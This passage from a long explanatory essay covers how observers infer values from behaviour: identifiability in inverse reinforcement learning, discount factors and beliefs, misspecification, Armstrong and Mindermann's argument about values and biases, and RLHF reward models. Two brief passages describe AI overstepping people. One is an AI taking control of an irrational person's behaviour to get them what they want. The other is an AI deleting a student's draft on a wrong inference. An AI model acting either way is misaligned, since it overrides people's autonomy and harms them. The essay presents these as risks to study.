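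A perfectly rational person reveals even less. If the employee always stays late, the observer learns that staying late is at least as good as leaving, but not how much better it is. Even a reward of zero for everything fits this behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. If the employee's choices are noisy and the noise follows the assumed formula, the observer can use how often the employee chooses each action to estimate how much better one is than another.

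### When the environment changes

The ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward only in the environment where the person made the choices. Skalse and Abate show this for all three behavioural models. Potential shaping adds the same amount to the total value of every policy, so the differences in value between policies stay the same. If the employee starts rested, always staying late beats always going home by 10 points in total under either of her reward functions. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this property to estimate such differences from the log-frequency reward, without knowing which reward in the family is true.

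Predictions can go wrong when the dynamics change. Suppose the employer lets anyone who stays late start later the next morning, so that staying late no longer makes the employee tired. The following reward functions all fit her earlier behaviour perfectly but give different predictions under the new schedule.

| Possible reward function | Stays late, old schedule | Stays late, new schedule |
|---|---|---|
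| Staying late earns 10, being tired costs 10 | 73% | over 99.99% |
| Staying late earns 1, being tired costs nothing | 73% | 73% |
| Staying late earns nothing, being tired earns 1.11 | 73% | 50% |

The observer can tell them apart by watching her under both schedules. Under the new one, both actions lead to the same state, so how often she stays late shows how much she values staying late in itself. Her choices under the old schedule then show how much she minds being tired. More generally, Rawat and Rust report that Cao and co-authors proved that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant. The observer must know both sets of dynamics, and the person's reward must be the same in both environments.

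Some changes do not help distinguish the three reward functions. If the employer pays a bonus worth 1 point for staying late under the old schedule, all three predict that she will stay late 88% of the time. The bonus makes staying late more attractive without changing what it leads to, so her response to it cannot show how much she minds being tired.

Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action add another ambiguity. Suppose a commuter's route is jammed half the time and clear otherwise. A reward of 5 for taking it, whatever the traffic, predicts the same choices as a reward of 10 when it is clear and 0 when it is jammed. If new traffic lights make jams rarer, the route becomes more attractive only under the second reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way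 exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing its expected reward, and multiplying by a positive number.

### Fixing part of the reward in advance

An observer with data from only one environment can choose a single reward function by making assumptions about it. Economists usually pick an anchor action in each state and assume that they know its reward. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine. The observer can solve for the value of every state from the frequency of the anchor action, then use the frequencies of the other actions to find their rewards.

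Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor fits the data perfectly but may give wrong predictions in a new environment. Both are right. An observer who assumes that going home earns the employee nothing, whether she is rested or tired, will recover the second reward function in the table. If the first reward function is the true one, the observer will wrongly predict that the new schedule won't affect how often she stays late.

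Some anchors are more credible. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which Lee and co-authors assume that a reader who stops reading gets no further reward from the story. This assumption lets them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from their wish to find out what happens later.

Machine learning researchers sometimes assume instead that the reward depends only on the state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and co-authors introduced in 2018, uses this assumption to separate the reward from the effects of the dynamics. In one experiment, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with the reward this method had learned developed a new crawling gait, while an ant trained by an imitation method that does not separate the reward from the dynamics failed completely. According to Kang, the method's theoretical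 guarantee also requires dynamics without randomness, sufficient coverage of the connections between states, and training that reaches an exact optimum.

The assumption suits an ant whose reward comes from where it moves, but it would mislead someone observing the employee. The observer would have to explain her choices entirely by a preference between being rested and being tired. Since she usually stays late, the observer would conclude that she enjoys being tired, as in the last row of the table.

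### An unknown discount factor

So far, the observer has known how much the employee cares about the future. Suppose now that the observer knows she loses 10 points for being tired, but doesn't know her discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.9, staying late must earn 10 points to explain her choices. If γ is 0.5, it only needs to earn 6. Her choices could mean that she values the work highly or that she gives little thought to how she will feel tomorrow.

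No amount of data on her policy can reveal her discount factor without further assumptions, because the log-frequency reward reproduces the policy for every discount factor. Under that reward, every state has a value of zero, so how much the future counts makes no difference. People may also be present-biased, meaning they give everything after today an extra discount. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the same difficulty arises in this case, because some reward function reproduces the choices once an observer fixes both discount parameters.

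Most studies fix the discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, note that studies which estimate it often find lower values. They count the equations in a standard model and find that identification needs at least one more restriction than there are states. Anchors provide one restriction per state, so at least one more is needed to identify the discount factor.

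The extra restriction can come from knowing that two situations offer the same immediate rewards but differ in what comes later. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference reflects how much they care about the future. Hao and colleagues also use weaker assumptions, such as that a payoff rises with some variable. They apply this to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, for a group of farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability, they find that these farmers' discount factor lies between 0.681 and 0.848, which is entirely outside the range that most studies assume.

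*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses changes in behaviour over time. In its example, a firm decides on each date whether to repair a machine that is either in good condition or worn. The immediate payoffs and the dynamics stay the same, but the value of having a good machine later changes, for example because a contract is about to end. The firm repairs a machine in good condition with probability 25.2% on the first date, 27.2% on the second and 33.6% on the third.

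Comparing the first two dates removes the immediate payoff of a repair and leaves the discount factor, γ, multiplied by an unknown change in the future cost of wear, so any discount factor fits. With a third date, the observer can compute the unknown change from later choices, because the model links the cost of wear on one date to its cost on the next. For a machine in good condition, the log-odds of repair rise by 0.1057 between the first two dates. Under the model, this rise must equal 0.1321γ, where the observer calculates 0.1321 from the dynamics and the choices on the second and third dates. The discount factor is therefore 0.80.

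The method needs behaviour to vary over time. If the firm repaired machines in any given condition at the same rate on every date, every discount factor would fit its behaviour. Problems with more than two states may need more dates. In Liu and Lin's simulations with four states, identification took three, four or five dates, depending on the dynamics.

### Unknown beliefs

The calculation also assumes that the firm knows how repairs affect wear. This is an example of what economists call rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities. If the assumption is false, an observer may mistake a person's false belief for one of their values.

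Suppose the employee wrongly believes that staying late makes her tired only half the time. If she loses 10 points when she is tired, the expected loss counts as 4.5 points today, so a reward of 5.5 points for staying late is enough to explain why she does it 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that she knows the truth will conclude that the reward is 10 points. If someone then corrects her belief, she will stay late only about 3% of the time, but the observer will still expect 73%.

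The log-frequency reward fits the person's choices whatever they believe, for the same reason that it fits them under every discount factor. If beliefs, rewards and discounting are all unknown, the employee's two choice frequencies would have to determine nine numbers: four rewards, four probabilities and γ. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the more general problem of finding all the world models, including the rewards, that could explain an agent's behaviour.

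An observer who knows the reward can instead infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and a simple form for the players' beliefs. These assumptions let the researchers infer, from where the players served, how the players thought each serve direction affected their chances of winning.

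Data that reveal a person's discount factor can also reveal their beliefs, if the observer already knows the discount factor. Liu and Lin note that An and co-authors used the same equations in 2021 but fixed the discount factor and solved for the beliefs. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor may therefore wrongly conclude that the person has false beliefs. Similarly, assuming the wrong beliefs may lead the observer to conclude that the person is impatient when they aren't.

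Sometimes an observer can identify part of a person's values without knowing their beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who must decide how much attention to pay to their options. In the simplest case, where people do not differ in ways the observer cannot see, the observer can identify one component of their utility even if their prior beliefs are wrong and unknown to the observer, but can identify only certain features of another component.

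### Which errors can the models tolerate?

No simple model describes people exactly, so it matters how far the inferred reward can be from the truth when the model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes a person behaves according to model f when the person actually behaves according to g. The observer looks for a reward function under which f predicts the person's behaviour. Model f is robust to misspecification with g if every reward function the observer could find is equivalent to the true one.

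The full definition adds three conditions: f must allow any behaviour that g can produce, it must lead to an equivalent reward when f is the true model, and it must differ from g. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they rank all policies the same way or, less strictly, if they have the same optimal policies. A second version only requires the inferred reward to be within some distance ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate construct distance measures that bound how much the person could lose if someone optimised the wrong reward.

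Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a simple test for the first version. If assuming f leads to an equivalent reward function when f is true, then f tolerates g exactly when behaviour under g matches behaviour under f with a different but equivalent reward function.

A model with the wrong noise level still passes this test. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and rewards twice as large, and doubling every reward does not change the ranking of policies. The same holds for α under maximum causal entropy. But because the data cannot separate the noise level from the size of the rewards, an observer who assumes the same noise level for everyone may conclude that a decisive person cares more than a hesitant one.

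If the observer only needs to find the optimal policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The person's choices can follow any pattern of noise, as long as every action has some chance and the most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Maximum causal entropy can violate this condition. In the example with two doors, suppose the route through the single exit is 0.1 points better than the others. A person with α = 1 still picks the other door 64% of the time, because it leads to more options. An observer using the Boltzmann model would wrongly conclude that the other door leads to the better route.

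The optimal model tolerates no errors by this test. It predicts the same optimal actions for any two reward functions that have the same optimal policies, so no other behaviour would lead to the right answer.

Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that, under the standard models, even mild errors in either can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the employee's discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward function in which staying late earns 891 points and being tired loses 1,000 then fits her choices exactly, since 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. With the true discount factor, this reward function makes staying late 9 points worse than going home. Someone using it to advise her would tell her never to stay late, although she is better off staying late every day.

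A small error in the dynamics has the same effect. Suppose the observer has the right discount factor but thinks that staying late makes her tired 99% of the time, when in fact it always does. A reward function in which staying late gains 892 points and being tired loses 1,000 then fits her choices. Under the true dynamics, the same reward function makes staying late 8 points worse than going home.

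These errors can be so large because the data place no limit on the potentials. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for one discount factor and one set of dynamics. If the observer has the wrong discount factor γ, shaping leaves an extra reward equal to the error in γ times the potential of the next state. However small the error, a large enough potential makes this extra reward outweigh the rest of the reward.

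This is a worst case, and an observer who avoids extreme rewards would not choose a reward function that subtracts 1,000 points for a day's tiredness. If the observer assumes that going home always earns nothing, discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9 lead to the same reward function for the employee, because her choices do not depend on whether she is tired. If they did, the wrong discount factor would generally change the inferred rewards.

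More data will not correct a false model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the reward is modelled as a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no such reward explains the person's behaviour, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting weights rather than the person's values.

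A more realistic behavioural model can reduce the error. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and co-authors that used several models from behavioural psychology. False models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models came closer to the behaviour that produced the data. To use a more realistic model, an observer has to know the person's biases or try to learn the whole planner from the same behaviour that is supposed to reveal the reward.

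## Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer cannot infer both a person's values and their biases from behaviour without assumptions that cannot come from observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into a policy, p(R). The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including foresight, false beliefs and bad habits. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data of this kind could not help. The observer still has to work out how much of the policy comes from the planner and how much from the reward function.

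An employee who stays late every day may love her work and plan her time well, or she may want to go home but always underestimate how long her tasks will take. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, but a helpful assistant should leave her to her work in the first case and help her get home in the second.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line because a planner may ignore the reward function. If the employee's planner makes her stay late whatever she wants, then her staying late is consistent with her hating every minute. This resembles explaining a person's choices by giving every menu its own preference ordering.

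Suppose the employee makes a single decision, to stay late or go home, and there are four candidate reward functions. She may strongly prefer staying, slightly prefer staying, slightly prefer going home or strongly prefer going home. A planner assigns one of the two actions to each reward function, so there are 2⁴ = 16 planners. The observer sees her stay late. For each reward function, 8 of the 16 planners would have made her stay. If the observer initially considered all 16 planners equally likely, whatever her reward function, then staying late had a probability of 50% under each reward function. Seeing her stay therefore leaves a uniform prior of 25% on each reward function unchanged.

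Watching her make more decisions does not help. With ten decisions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies and 1,024⁴ planners, and a complete record of her choices still leaves 1,024³ planners for each reward function. An observer can, however, reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping by watching the person in other environments.

The probabilities do change if the observer assumes something about the planner. If the observer assumes that the planner picks the preferred action for at least three of the four reward functions, only five planners are possible, one that is always right and four that are each wrong for one reward function. Four of the five make the employee stay if she prefers staying, but only one does if she prefers going home. After seeing her stay late, the observer is therefore 80% sure that she prefers staying. If the observer instead assumes that the planner is wrong for at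 least three of the four reward functions, that probability is 20%. Under both assumptions, there was a 50% chance that she would stay late, so seeing her stay does not make either assumption more likely.

### How much could an AI lose?

Suppose an AI system has to act for someone without knowing their reward function. Its regret is how far its policy falls short of the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors about AI systems that observe a corrupted version of their reward. It implies that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

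The bound of one half comes from pairing each reward function with its negative. Suppose the largest possible regret is 20, because the best policy scores 10 under some reward function R and the worst scores −10. An AI whose policy scores 4 under R has a regret of 6. If the true reward function is −R, the same policy scores −4 while the best scores 10, so the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for every policy, so one of them is always at least 10. Since the behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, the observer can't rule out the worse case.

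A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that this result was hardly new, given Everitt's theorem (NIPS, 2018). The reviewer thought the important contribution was the argument that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit their data, scientists favour the simpler ones, a practice known as Occam's razor. A planner that keeps the employee at work against all her wishes seems contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in that program.

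By this measure, several absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" ones and a reversed version of whichever explanation we find sensible.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
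| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the worst thing for her |
| Reversed: does with each reward function what the sensible planner does with its negative | The negative of the sensible reward function | She wants the opposite of what we think |

A few more lines of code can turn a program for any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour into a degenerate explanation. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, and the extra lines wrap that policy in an indifferent planner or in a reward function for "doing what she does". Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The reversed explanation adds little more than two minus signs, which cancel out and leave her behaviour unchanged.

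Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy explanations also survive if the planner is allowed to read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is always zero, while limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy and anti-greedy ones. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But an explanation could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others, since it could then divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

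### What the proofs leave open

The proofs depend on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the code "0" and all others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which converting any explanation into one of the four in the table adds at most c bits, where c seems intuitively low. The results follow almost immediately from this definition. The NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted paper put no upper limit on a similar constant. If the constant is large, the degenerate explanations are only some of an enormous number of fairly simple ones.

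Even if c is small, these results don't show that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate explanations. Suppose the sensible explanation takes a million bits, no shorter program produces the employee's behaviour, and the indifferent explanation takes 100 bits more. The prior then makes the sensible explanation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the indifferent one. The prior favours the degenerate explanations only if some much shorter program produces her behaviour without using a sensible planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such a program exists.

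The argument about the reversed explanation does not depend on the conjecture. A pair of minus signs adds only a few bits, and which version needs them depends on the language. One version is shorter if the language has a short command for finding the largest number in a list, and the other is shorter if the short command finds the smallest. So even if simplicity eliminated the degenerate explanations, an observer could not reliably use it to tell whether the employee wants something or wants to avoid it.

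Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with informal arguments. A sensible explanation must describe biases in great detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The explanation must specify how strong this anchoring bias is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

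This argument is weak on its own because human behaviour is also extremely complex, and only relative complexity matters. If the brain produces behaviour by something like wanting and planning, the sensible explanation might still be the shortest program for that behaviour, despite its detail.

A better argument is that judgements about mistakes seem to contain information that is not in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If the same behaviour allows many verdicts about what was a mistake, specifying one set makes the program longer. The degenerate explanations avoid this extra length because their verdicts are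 trivial, with the employee either never wrong or always wrong. However, the sensible verdicts would add little length if a short program could work them out from the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people have, in effect, looked for such a program for thousands of years without finding it. But physicists have not found a complete set of laws either, and few of them conclude that simplicity is a bad guide. A degenerate theory could even describe the history of the universe with no initial conditions and laws that simply list everything that happens. The comparison is limited, because a physicist can usually test a suspicious theory with a new experiment. The observer here already knows what the employee would do in every situation, so further experiments on her behaviour would reveal nothing new.

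The submitted version of the paper proved a formal version of the conjecture by assuming that judgements of bias remain complex even when one knows the behaviour. The NIPS reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing. The assumption remains a plausible claim about human psychology, and neither side has measured the length of any program.

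### Would other kinds of data help?

The theorem still applies if the observer asks the employee what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she wishes she went home earlier, the indifferent planner produces that sentence along with everything else she does. Her statement is evidence of her values only if the observer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision can help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives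 of each other in this situation.

If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which explanation of her behaviour is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But the observer has to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. With a human Alice, the observer would have to find out what the activity in her brain represents.

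A rule for reading values from code can be simple even if the values are complex. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, an online post, describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the scores as the agent's reward function. Applied to a human brain, it would find nothing and report a reward of zero. A rule that works on humans would need assumptions about how human minds are organised. Treating the scoring component as what the agent values is always an assumption, because the code does not label anything as a value.

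Brain data have the same limit, as *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* illustrates with a model of addiction. In the model, a smoker's choices reflect a weighted average of long-run and short-run utility, and seeing a cigarette temporarily reduces the weight on long-run utility. Brain recordings might identify when this happens, which people recall poorly afterwards. But the recordings don't show whether the cigarettes smoked at those moments were mistakes, so an economist who counts them as mistakes is making a separate judgement.

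### Do shared judgements count as evidence?

People constantly infer one another's values from behaviour. They largely agree in their judgements, the person being judged often confirms them, and the judgements help predict what that person does next. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem.

*Is my result wrong*, a follow-up post, attributes this success to assumptions that people share. Evolution has given humans similar "empathy modules" for estimating what others want, so two people who watch a third usually reach similar conclusions. The third person applies much the same module to their own thoughts, and so tends to agree with them. On this account, the inference should work less well with unfamiliar cultures, and worse still with minds very unlike ours.

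Agreement between people is good evidence of what they count as a mistake. If "mistake" just means what people would count as one on reflection, an observer needs no other evidence. But agreement cannot show that the shared standard is correct. Accurate prediction cannot show this either, because every pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy predicts it equally well.

One commenter on the post objects that the same reasoning would prove that computers have no files. A physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and could divide its workings into "files" in countless absurd ways. Yet files are real, and we can roughly define them as what appears in the file viewer. The commenter suggests a similar definition of values, under which people's actions serve their values better than most alternative actions would.

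This definition excludes the indifferent explanation, in which no action is better than any other, and the anti-greedy one, in which the person always does as badly as possible. It also excludes the reverse of any explanation in which the person does fairly well. But it allows the greedy explanation, in which the employee's only desire is to do whatever she does. Excluding it requires a further assumption, such as that her values do not simply refer to her own behaviour.

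### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. A normative assumption distinguishes between explanations that predict the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can confirm it. They compare their result to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. According to *Normative assumptions*, another online post, such assumptions are part of what defines a reward function, rather than a means of discovering one that is already there. Someone who believes there are facts about values can make the same assumptions and call them true.

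The post gives the example of a person who is equally likely to receive a sword or an iPhone as a gift. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. To an observer with no assumptions, these statements are just sounds she makes after certain events. The observer may add the normative assumption that expressions of regret reveal what people want, and conclude that she prefers the sword. Even then, she might be completely irrational. She could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying.

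Suppose that she can also influence which gift she gets, and tries to get the sword. She now seems rational both in pursuing the gift and in talking about it. An observer who still thinks she is bad at lying would need a more complex planner that is rational about gifts but irrational about speech. Simplicity now counts against that explanation, but only because the normative assumption has already fixed which gift she wants.

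The assumption about regret also has exceptions. Someone may praise a present she dislikes when thanking a beloved but formal relative. If the observer needs a long list of exceptions, biases again become hard to tell from values. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* makes the stronger general claim that no simple definition separates a bias from a preference unless it draws on human judgement.

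Programmers may introduce normative judgements without noticing. *Is my result wrong* gives the example of programmers building a detector for clickbait, articles that people click on but would not really want to read. They collect examples and adjust the system until its classifications look right. Both steps require a normative judgement about what readers really want, although the work feels like ordinary debugging.

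A more scientific-sounding assumption is that people's biases make good use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. An observer could then treat behaviour as optimal for that environment and infer people's goals from it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also point out that it equates people's goals with evolution's, which they think is certainly wrong.

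Normative assumptions matter especially when an AI can influence the behaviour it learns from. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their behaviour is consistent both with discovering that they like the product and with the advertisement overriding their real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people would not be safe even if the AI inferred their preferences correctly. An AI that knows exactly what an imperfectly rational person wants, and cares only about getting it for them, does better by taking control of their behaviour than by letting them make mistakes.

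### Inferring specific biases

Researchers who build working systems avoid the theorem by considering only certain planners. An early example, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd if it arrives after a delay of d. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. A person who discounts this way would therefore choose the $110 today but prefer the $100 by day 30.

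In their model, a simulated person walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given the route. If Alice is naive about her weakness, her route implies that she values the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop.

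When the model saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, it gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what the simulated person "really" wanted by human standards, so they asked 50 people to judge the same episodes. Of these, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so opinion may have been evenly split.

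The judges' assumptions also affected how they explained a single walk. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen signs that the person liked the café, and knew that the person was well informed, gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In another, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned an ordinary preference or a false belief, for example that the person did not know a nearer doughnut shop was open.

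The model can infer values because every planner it considers tries, with some bias and error, to get what the person wants, which rules out the reversed explanation. The values it infers therefore depend on which biases are listed, and Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, warn that a wrong list can be harmful. They imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An AI that explained this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

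### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes a map with rewards on it and outputs a person's moves. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption alone does not rule out the reversed explanation, so they needed another. One version assumes that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal planners and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

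They tested the methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. There were six kinds of people: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a short-sighted planner, one who overestimated how reliably their moves would succeed, and one who underestimated it. They simulated each kind with and without random errors. Every test used 8,000 demonstrations, and in tests where the observer knew some of the rewards, it knew them for 7,000 of the demonstrations. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that someone would obtain by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function. The table below averages the published scores over the six kinds of people.

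| How the observer models planning | Without random errors | With random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learned with neither form of help | 3% | 3% | 3% |
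| Near-optimal planning, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network could only approximate good planning. With an optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. The table supports this conclusion for people who make no random errors. The exact calculation scored 96% for them, even though five of the six have biases that it does not account for. For people who do make random errors, the learned planners scored far higher.

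The network that had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start illustrates the theorem. When the walls of the maze changed, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, more than any other model, but it recovered almost nothing of the person's values. The exact calculation recovered the values almost perfectly, yet it predicted only 26% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. An observer who chose between these models by how well they predict behaviour would therefore pick the one that is worst at recovering the person's values.

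Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will be entirely free of error, whether researchers write it by hand or learn it from data. Recent work has mostly looked for narrower assumptions that let an observer infer one part of the planner or the reward function.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) take the rewards as known and infer what a driver tends to overlook. In their model, a driver plans with a picture of the road that leaves out some objects. The driver is more likely to use a picture that leads to good driving, contains few objects and fits the driver's habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to ignore ice. A moderate bias of this kind makes a simulated driver cross one ice patch but avoid a more dangerous one, and a strong bias makes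 the driver cross both.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 drives each. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attend to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias has little effect on their behaviour. An observer may therefore know least about the biases that would do the most damage if they took effect. The researchers also applied the method to road scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company, but again with simulated drivers.

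Another approach is to assume that people improve. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well, such as a beginner at a game. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that the learner's behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational person. They prove that some methods of inferring the reward are then guaranteed to work, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. This approach replaces the assumption that the person already acts well with the assumption that practice brings their behaviour closer to their values.

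Even when researchers know what kind of bias a person has, several explanations may fit the person's choices, as with shortlists and limited attention. Some economists would use data other than choices to select among them. But *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that such data may not exist, and that an economist who wants to judge the person's welfare must still decide which explanation to use.

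## What does a single-score reward model recover from comparisons?

Companies that train language models on human judgements rarely try to model people's biases. They ask people which of two answers is better, and assume that each answer has a single score that people perceive with some noise. A reward model then estimates the scores from the comparisons. This model of choice is rigid enough that comparisons can contradict it, but training produces scores even when they do.

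### From comparisons to scores

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then train it further on good answers written by people. Since people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, the developers then collect comparisons. In one example, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer just said "Jacob Zuma", and the person preferred the other, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that it might be out of date. A reward model learns from many such comparisons how to score answers. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

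Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring a equal the difference in scores. A difference of 0 means that people choose each answer half the time, a difference of 1 means that they choose the better one 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

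Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the average loss across comparisons. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the preferred answer. If that probability is 73%, the loss is 0.31, and if it is 27%, the loss is 1.31.

### What comparisons determine when scores exist

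Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the overall level. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and a chain of comparisons connects all the answers, comparisons determine everything else about the scores. The log-odds of choosing a over b give one difference and the log-odds of choosing b over c give another, which together place all three answers on one scale. But if people compare a only with b, and c only with d, raising the scores of c and d by the same amount doesn't affect the fit.

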